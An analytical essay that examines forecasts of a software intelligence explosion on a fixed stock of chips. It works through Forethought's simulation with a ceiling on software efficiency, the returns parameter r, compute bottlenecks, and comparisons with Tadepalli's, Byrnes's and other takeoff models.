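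Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this progress by almost a factor of ten.

Forethought's largest factor, Besiroglu's 4.5 OOM, is also a downward calculation. It is the compute someone could save while matching the brain's performance. Forethought uses it for an upward limit, which is valid only if the gain stays the same when developers spend the saved compute on more capability. That isn't guaranteed, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM changed with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with language models.

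Fixed tasks can still test whether gains carry over to harder targets. If a method helps a small model but not a large one, researchers shouldn't count it towards the upward limit. Muon has passed such a test, because developers now use it in much larger models than those in the speedrun.

### Problems with the brain comparison

The brain's computing rate is uncertain. If each of its 10^14 synapses handles one signal a second and each signal counts as one operation, the brain does 10^14 FLOP per second. Ten operations per signal would give Forethought's 10^15. Nobody knows how much of the chemistry inside a synapse a computer would have to imitate. Each tenfold error in the rate changes the estimated gap between the AI and the brain by one OOM, so the range of 2 to 6 OOMs allows for a hundredfold error in either direction if the other estimates are right.

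But Forethought separately assumes that a FLOP is as useful to an AI as to the brain. Current AI systems outperform people at some tasks and do worse at others, so no single exchange rate between AI and brain FLOP can be right for all tasks. If an AI got ten times as much research out of each FLOP as the brain does, the same 10^28 FLOP run would be closer to the brain's efficiency than Forethought supposes. In the March paper, Forethought acknowledges that the rate could be wrong in either direction.

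The AI may also have to learn more than one person does. Forethought's AI has to replace every researcher at a company, including specialists in chips, data and training methods. If it needed the separate learning of 1,000 people, the human figure for comparison would be 10^27 FLOP, and the AI would be only one OOM less efficient than the brain. That is an extreme case, because researchers share most of their schooling and much of their expertise. But even ten lifetimes of distinct learning would reduce the gap from 4 OOM to 3.

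The 10^24 FLOP figure also leaves out evolution. A child doesn't start as a blank network, because the brain's structure and learning rules evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Counting that process would make the brain look far less efficient, perhaps less efficient than the AI.

Forethought's omission of evolution is defensible if the question is where the limit lies. The 10^28 FLOP figure also excludes the decades of experiments that produced the training method, so the comparison is between one training run and one lifetime. Evolution also passes on little information, since the human genome holds only about 10^9 bits, or roughly 125 megabytes, and the learning algorithm has to fit into that. Once researchers have an equally good starting design, they can use it in every training run without repeating the search.

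The omission matters more for whether anyone will find such a design. The brain shows that learning as efficiently as it does is physically possible, but not that AI researchers could discover how to do it with a fixed stock of chips, even with thousands of times as much labour as today.

### Where progress could stop first

Erdil and Barnett are much more pessimistic about a software intelligence explosion. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI research needs both thinking and experimental data, and that more of one may not make up for a shortage of the other. With a fixed stock of chips, experiments become a bottleneck. Erdil and Barnett don't claim that software is near its limit.

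Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity below 1, no amount of one input can fully make up for a lack of the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and say that a similar figure for AI research would end the explosion within one OOM. The standard formula is

research input = (½L^s + ½C^s)^(1/s)

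where L is labour and C is compute for experiments, both as multiples of today's level. (The equal weights are an assumption.) An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to an s of about −0.4. If C stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, L^s falls to zero and research input approaches 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise gives a maximum speed of progress of six times today's at this elasticity. That maximum doesn't limit how efficient software can become. If abundant AI labour immediately made progress six times as fast, then with Forethought's middle value for β, 0.25, the speed would fall back to today's level only after software had become 6^4, or about 1,300, times as efficient. Progress would then continue more slowly. So the speed of progress could rise by less than one OOM while software efficiency still improved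 by three OOM or more.

Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that manufacturing is weak evidence about AI research. They also note that compute for AI experiments and AI software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other areas of software. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well extra thinking could replace them. An elasticity of substitution of 1 or more between thinking and experiments would remove the cap on speed, but nobody has a good estimate of it for AI research.

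The need for experiments could especially slow upward progress. A lab with 10^21 FLOP per second could complete only three training runs of 10^28 FLOP a year, even if it did nothing else. If it uses every efficiency gain to make its next AI more capable instead of cheaper to train, a full-scale test always takes 10^28 FLOP. Discoveries that work only at full scale would come slowly, even with millions of AI researchers. Forethought accepts that constraints like this could worsen returns while software is still far from the limit, but it also thinks returns could stay near their current level until software is within one OOM of the limit.

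Davidson gave a smaller number in an earlier report on AI takeoff. In the discussion under *The AI explosion might never happen*, the post's author quotes him as about 65% confident that AI-driven software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware, with a median guess that the acceleration would last for 2 to 3 OOM. This is compatible with the later range of 6 to 16 OOM, which runs to the limit where r reaches zero, because acceleration ends earlier, when r falls below 1. In Forethought's middle estimates, progress also slows after a few OOM.

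The post's author thinks progress may become harder around human level, since AI systems would by then have little left to learn from text that people write. An OpenAI employee replied that AIs could learn from each other's work, as mathematicians build on each other's proofs, and guessed that there was room for "several OOMs at least". Neither had measurements to settle this. But if a shortage of data stopped progress at human level, that would be little evidence of how efficiently an AI with better data could learn.

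### Gains that don't fit on one scale

Steven Byrnes doubts that past progress is good evidence for many more orders of magnitude of the same kind of improvement. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the Transformer and the proper choice of its settings, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and several of his figures are guesses.

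He puts engineering for a particular set of chips and a particular model in a separate category. A careless first version might leave room for a 20-fold speed-up, and a version that took many months of work might still leave room for a threefold one. These gains have a ceiling, like the gains from better utilisation in the speedrun. When developers change the chips or the model, they have to redo much of the work just to keep utilisation where it was. Someone who counts each round of this work as new efficiency, in addition to the growth in compute, counts the same progress twice.

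Byrnes uses Karpathy's nanochat, a program for training a small chatbot, as a check. Training a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests costs about $73 with nanochat, compared with $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. If this plausible split is roughly right, software became about 100 times as efficient in seven years, and better learning algorithms account for only about a third of the doublings in software efficiency.

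Other advances don't obviously reduce the compute needed for a fixed task. Byrnes includes training on human feedback, long chains of reasoning, tool use, and the ability to handle images. Forethought counts many such changes as software progress and expresses them in OOM of effective compute. This is convenient for a forecast, but it requires a judgment about how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. In some cases no amount would, because a model that can't process images won't learn to do so from more text.

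Byrnes tentatively concludes that developers usually get close to the best a given approach can do fairly quickly. But he expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace language models, and thinks it could reach general intelligence with very little training compute. If so, today's approach could be near its efficiency limit while the limit across all approaches is still far away.

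## A forecast of a software intelligence explosion with a ceiling

Forethought produced its range of 6 to 16 OOM for a simulation of what happens once AI systems do all of a company's AI research. In the simulation, the company's stock of chips stays fixed and software improves until it reaches the ceiling. The forecast depends at least as much on how quickly r, the returns to research, falls as software improves as it does on the height of the ceiling.

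### One doubling at a time

The simulation advances by one doubling of software at a time. After each doubling, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. This changes the pace of progress in two ways:

- The extra labour doubles the pace p times. Forethought's middle value for p is 0.3, so twice the labour makes progress 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. The gain is small because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and because experiments need chips that the company can't add.
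- Further improvements are harder to find, which halves the pace p/r times.

Combining the two gives

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If p is 0.3, each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 5% more when r is 0.8.

So far this is the standard law of motion, which has no ceiling. Forethought adds the ceiling with a second rule:

next r = last r − (starting r / number of doublings from the start to the ceiling)

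For example, if r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away, r falls by 0.03 with each doubling. It drops below 1 after seven doublings, falls to 0.6 after 20, and reaches zero after 40, when no amount of research can improve the software further.

### Four inputs

Each run of the simulation draws four numbers at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
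| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 OOM | 11 OOM | 16 OOM |
| p, the returns to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up comes from replacing each human researcher with 30 copies of an AI that thinks 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers gave survey answers that imply a speed-up of 10× when they estimated the total directly, and 28× when they estimated each source separately. The law of motion gives about 15×, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't lead to duplicated work. Forethought chose 8× to be cautious, since weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements already.

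The simulation measures software by how much AI labour it provides, and assumes that this now doubles every three months. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency alone. Forethought shortens this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run. It then halves the six months to three because more efficient training also produces smarter models, and it considers this gain worth as much as another doubling of the number of AI researchers. With a speed-up of 8×, the first doubling takes 11 days.

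### What counts as a year of progress

Forethought reports its results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. It credits half of recent progress to software and half to additional compute. A year of progress from software alone therefore requires two ordinary years' worth of software improvement, or eight software doublings.

The ceiling needs the same conversion. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away as 6 to 16 years of progress, with four doublings of effective compute in each year. Each of these doublings presumably counts as two software doublings, as in the step from six months to three, which puts the middle ceiling 88 software doublings away. If each counted as one, even the highest ceiling would be only 64 software doublings away, yet 18% of the runs achieve ten years of progress, or 80 software doublings,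 within a year.

With that ceiling and every other input at its middle value, the company would get roughly 35 software doublings in the first year, equivalent to a little over four years of AI progress.

### Results

These are the shares of runs that reach three or ten years of progress:

| Version | 3 years within one year | 10 years within one year | 3 years within four months | 10 years within four months |
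|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual build-up | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

In the version with retraining time, a company has to train each new generation of AI, and that training has to get shorter as progress speeds up. Some of the software gains go into shortening it, so the pace of progress changes more gradually, but including retraining hardly affects the results.

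In the gradual version, AI's contribution to research grows over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of ten years of progress within one year almost doubles, while the chance of three years of progress in that time barely changes. Forethought attributes the stronger results to different inputs: this version begins earlier, when software is less advanced, so it uses a middle r of 1.7 and a ceiling 14 orders of magnitude away.

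The ceiling rules out some outcomes before the simulation starts. In 40% of runs, it is too close to allow ten years of progress. Forethought also concludes that AI progress over a year won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. This follows from the range chosen for the ceiling, since 30 years of progress would take 30 OOM and the highest ceiling is 16 OOM away.

### How an r of 1.4 became 1.2

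The middle value of r begins with the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and goes through five adjustments:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| × 2 | Efficient training also produces smarter AI | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | The largest available scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
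| − 0.5 | Software will be nearer its ceiling by the time AI takes over | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the initial one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel.

For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of AI labour, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The second adjustment is a judgement. As a check, Forethought also estimates r without counting smarter models, gets a value between 1 and 2, and calls this broadly consistent with 1.2. But this estimate omits the three downward adjustments, and applying them in the same proportions would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6.

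The discount for experiments looks too small by the simulation's own equation, which gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, it would have produced half of the measured progress. The r for labour alone would then fall from 4 to 2 rather than 3, and the other two discounts would lower it to about 0.8. Forethought applies a milder discount because the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Growth in compute hasn't allowed labs to run more of these experiments, since the biggest runs have grown too.

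### Whether the last two discounts overlap

The factor 9/16 is the ratio of the two doubling times for image classification, nine months at the moving frontier and 16 months for AlexNet's fixed accuracy. Forethought attributes the difference to hardware. Each increase in the available scale let researchers try ideas that nobody could have tested before, and this stops when the stock of chips is fixed. (A footnote adds that the AlexNet series needed less and less hardware over time, so progress at a truly constant scale might be slightly faster.)

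The last discount assumes that r falls linearly from 1.7 to zero over the remaining 10 OOM, or 0.17 per OOM. Forethought expects about 3 OOM of progress by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5.

If hardware explains the difference between nine and 16 months, the two discounts cover different things and both belong in the estimate. But progress on a fixed target can also slow because the target is close to its own floor. In that case, the 9/16 would lower r because AlexNet's accuracy had come to require little compute, and the last discount would lower it again because AI software as a whole will be closer to its ceiling. Only the last discount would be relevant to AI research. Without the 9/16, r would be 3 before the last discount and 2.1 after it.

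This double counting probably explains little of the difference, because EfficientNet was probably still far above the floor.

A clearer problem is that Forethought uses two different ceilings. The last discount puts the ceiling 10 OOM above today's software. That would leave 7 OOM after 3 OOM of progress, but the simulation starts with 11. If 11 OOM remain when AI takes over, the ceiling is 14 OOM above today's software, and by then r has fallen from 1.7 to 1.3 rather than 1.2. The version with a gradual build-up avoids this mismatch because it starts with 14 OOM and an r of 1.7.

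### Two paths to the same ceiling

Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with every doubling, but says this could easily be very wrong in either direction. Under the excess model from the simulated task, r instead stays almost constant until software is within about one order of magnitude of the ceiling, then drops quickly.

Suppose that both paths start at an r of 1.2 with the ceiling 11 OOM away. Under the steady decline, r is down to 1 when software has covered a sixth of the distance:

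11 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 1.8 OOM

Under the excess model, r reaches 1 when efficiency is a sixth of its maximum, which is only 0.8 OOM below the ceiling:

11 − log₁₀(6) = 10.2 OOM

Forethought's rule for doubling times then gives the pace along each path. The following figures are illustrative, not a forecast, and assume a p of 0.3, a first doubling of 11 days, and 3.3 software doublings per OOM.

| | Steady decline | Excess model |
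|---|---|---|
| r falls below 1 after | 1.8 OOM | 10.2 OOM |
| Fastest pace, compared with the start | 1.1× | 3× |
| Time to gain 3 OOM | 3.4 months | 3.2 months |
| Time to gain 6 OOM | 8 months | 5.5 months |
| Time to gain 9 OOM | 4 years | 7 months |

The two paths are almost the same for the first 3 orders of magnitude but very different by the ninth. Which path is right therefore has little effect on the chance of making three years of progress in one year, but a large effect on the chance of making ten.

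The difference would be larger if each OOM counted as more software doublings. With 88 software doublings to the ceiling, the pace would peak at about 1.3 times its initial level under the steady decline and about 18 times under the excess model.

The doubling-time rule slightly overstates the pace of progress in the excess model, because it leaves out the direct slowdown as the excess runs out. Calculating the path from the model itself puts the peak at 9.6 OOM instead of 10.2, with a pace 2.9 times the initial one.

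The excess model describes a single fixed task, and progress in AI software could slow long before the ceiling for other reasons. For example, the company might need experiments too large for its chips. The steady decline in r could be a sensible allowance for such problems, but under Forethought's rule, moving the ceiling twice as far away halves the rate at which r falls, and a shortage of chips for experiments would not explain that.

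### How errors in r change the forecast

An error in the starting r affects whether progress accelerates at all, how long the acceleration lasts, and how fast progress gets. The next table applies the steady decline to the starting values of r that follow from the objections above, using the same 11 OOM ceiling and other inputs as the comparison of the two paths.

| Starting r | Assumption behind it | Share of the range above 1 | Acceleration ends after | Fastest pace |
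|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Larger discount for fixed experiment compute | 39% | It never begins | 1× |
| 1.2 | Forethought's middle value | 58% | 1.8 OOM (2.4 months) | 1.1× |
| 1.3 | One ceiling used throughout | 63% | 2.8 OOM (3.2 months) | 1.3× |
| 2.1 | No discount for hardware scale | 84% | 5.8 OOM (3.6 months) | 3.9× |

(The third column keeps Forethought's range, from a third of the middle value to three times as much.)

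If an estimate of r is too low because it comes from a task near its floor, it would make an explosion look less likely and shorter than it would really be. If the true value were 2.1 and a forecaster used 1.2, the forecast would miss two thirds of the orders of magnitude gained during acceleration.

Treating a correct initial r as constant causes the opposite error. A forecaster who started with r at 1.2 and left out the ceiling would expect progress to keep accelerating until efficiency became infinite after about 11 months. If r instead declines steadily, progress slows down again before the end of the third month.

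The initial speed-up can produce a lot of progress even if progress never accelerates afterwards. At a constant 8 times the recent software pace, the company would get four years of AI progress in its first year. This is why Forethought can estimate a 57% chance of three years of progress within one year, even though r starts only slightly above 1, or below it, in many of the runs where that happens.

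### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

Forethought's simulation combines everything that makes AI research more productive into one number, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible. By the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

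In Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, AI research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. The tasks complement each other, so abundant work on one can't fully make up for too little on another.

If AI could do its share of the tasks in unlimited quantity, total research would still have a maximum:

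most research possible = human researchers / (share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can replace another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows at most about 6 times as much research as the human researchers could do alone, and automating 90% allows at most about 370 times as much. Efficiency gains therefore eventually stop helping unless capability also grows. If capability grows but efficiency doesn't, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour never rises.

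A software intelligence explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both measures. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides two growth rates, both as natural logarithms per year:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research staff = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 means AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, and the 0.86 means research staff grows about 2.4-fold.

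Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time. He assumes AI can do every task up to its time horizon, and that long tasks become rarer at a steady rate. On METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of horizon growth to software, and counting only that share gives capability returns of 3.45.

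| | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws.

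The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

The model omits compute for experiments, and a shortage of it could hold back an explosion. When AI surpasses the best human researchers at a task, the model counts this only as an efficiency gain on that task, although some forecasters expect superhuman research judgement to drive much of an explosion.

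### A floor could decide the efficiency condition

Tadepalli derives his rate of efficiency progress from fixed tasks, where a floor causes bias. His main source is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that better software cuts the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score about threefold a year. He combines this with three estimates for training.

The efficiency returns are only 7% above the threshold, so even a distant floor could change whether the measured value exceeds it. On a task that uses ten times its minimum compute, the excess model lowers the measured r by 10%. If all the tasks behind the estimate were at that level, the true efficiency returns would be about 1.2. If they used twice their minimum compute, the true value would be about 2.1.

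The choice of score matters even more, because prices fell much faster for high GPQA Diamond scores than for low ones. If we remove the same amount of hardware progress from both price trends, Tadepalli's formula gives efficiency returns of about 3.6 for the highest band of scores in Gundlach and colleagues' data and 0.2 for the lowest. Floors may explain part of that difference, but nobody has shown how much.

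Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to prevent an explosion should focus on slowing efficiency progress, and calculates that cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at his central estimate. If the true returns were 1.2 and a floor had obscured them, the necessary cut would be about 16%.

### Why a ceiling rules out an explosion by definition

Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as one in which the growth rate keeps rising by some minimum percentage for every 1% improvement in AI technology. This must hold as the level of technology grows without limit, so a temporary acceleration does not count.

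No model with a ceiling on efficiency can meet this definition. If a chip can do only a limited amount of research, a fixed stock of chips can supply only a limited amount of AI labour, so total research has a maximum even after adding the human researchers. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, the growth rate eventually falls towards zero. With a ceiling, the share of draws with an explosion would be 0% instead of 49%, even if software first improved a trillionfold within a year.

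His calculation is still evidence about whether progress would accelerate at the start. With a ceiling, a useful forecast would estimate how far software improves before it slows down and how fast it improves on the way. Efficiency returns of 1.07 are little help in forecasting either without a path for r. For example, if the ceiling is again 11 OOM and capability never holds research back, acceleration under the steady decline would end after 0.7 OOM, and the pace would rise by only about 2%. Under the excess model, acceleration would last for 9.8 OOM, but the pace would rise only about 1.5-fold, because returns of 1.07 are barely enough to accelerate.

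A permanent limit on capability would matter less at first. If 1% of research tasks always needed people, total research could still grow to about 130,000 times what the human researchers could do alone. Efficiency would have to improve enormously before that limit became the main constraint.

### What a ceiling would change in other takeoff models

Other models of AI takeoff include different sources of growth, so the same ceiling on software would affect them differently.

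Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, covers better chips and growing spending on compute as well as software, according to Forethought. It also covers the period when AI can do only part of the research. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* relies mainly on estimates of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance.

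Two models from 2026 are closer to Tadepalli's. Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach apples up to a certain height. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, separates efficiency from capability as Tadepalli does, but focuses on directly measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another.

| Model | Main constraint or source of growth | Effect of a ceiling on software |
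|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Software on fixed chips | Ends progress, after r has fallen steadily to zero |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency and capability on fixed chips | Rules out an explosion as he defines it |
| Davidson (2023) | Software, chips and spending | Removes one source of growth, while chips and spending can continue |
| GATE | Tasks that complement each other | Adds to the limit set by tasks AI can't do |
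| *AI 2027* | Research time between milestones | Matters only if it comes before the last milestone |
| Cunningham and Shetty | The hardest task AI can do | Little direct effect, because AI labour is already abundant |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Measured responses | Makes responses measured today too strong for later stages |

The last column describes what would happen if a ceiling were added to each model's basic structure. In a model like GATE, the tasks that AI can't do may slow progress sharply while software is still far from any ceiling.

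*AI 2027* can be compared directly with Forethought's ceiling. In its middle forecast, AI goes from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligent AI researcher in eight months, a gain that Forethought roughly equates with six years of AI progress. Five months later, AI is superintelligent in every cognitive field. If that last step takes four more years' worth of progress, the whole sequence amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months.

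At one OOM per year of progress, this needs a ceiling at least 10 OOM away, and 40% of Forethought's range is below that. Even a higher ceiling might not be enough if r declines steadily. Forethought's simulation gives about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than the middle forecast of *AI 2027*, but that figure depends heavily on the assumed path of r.
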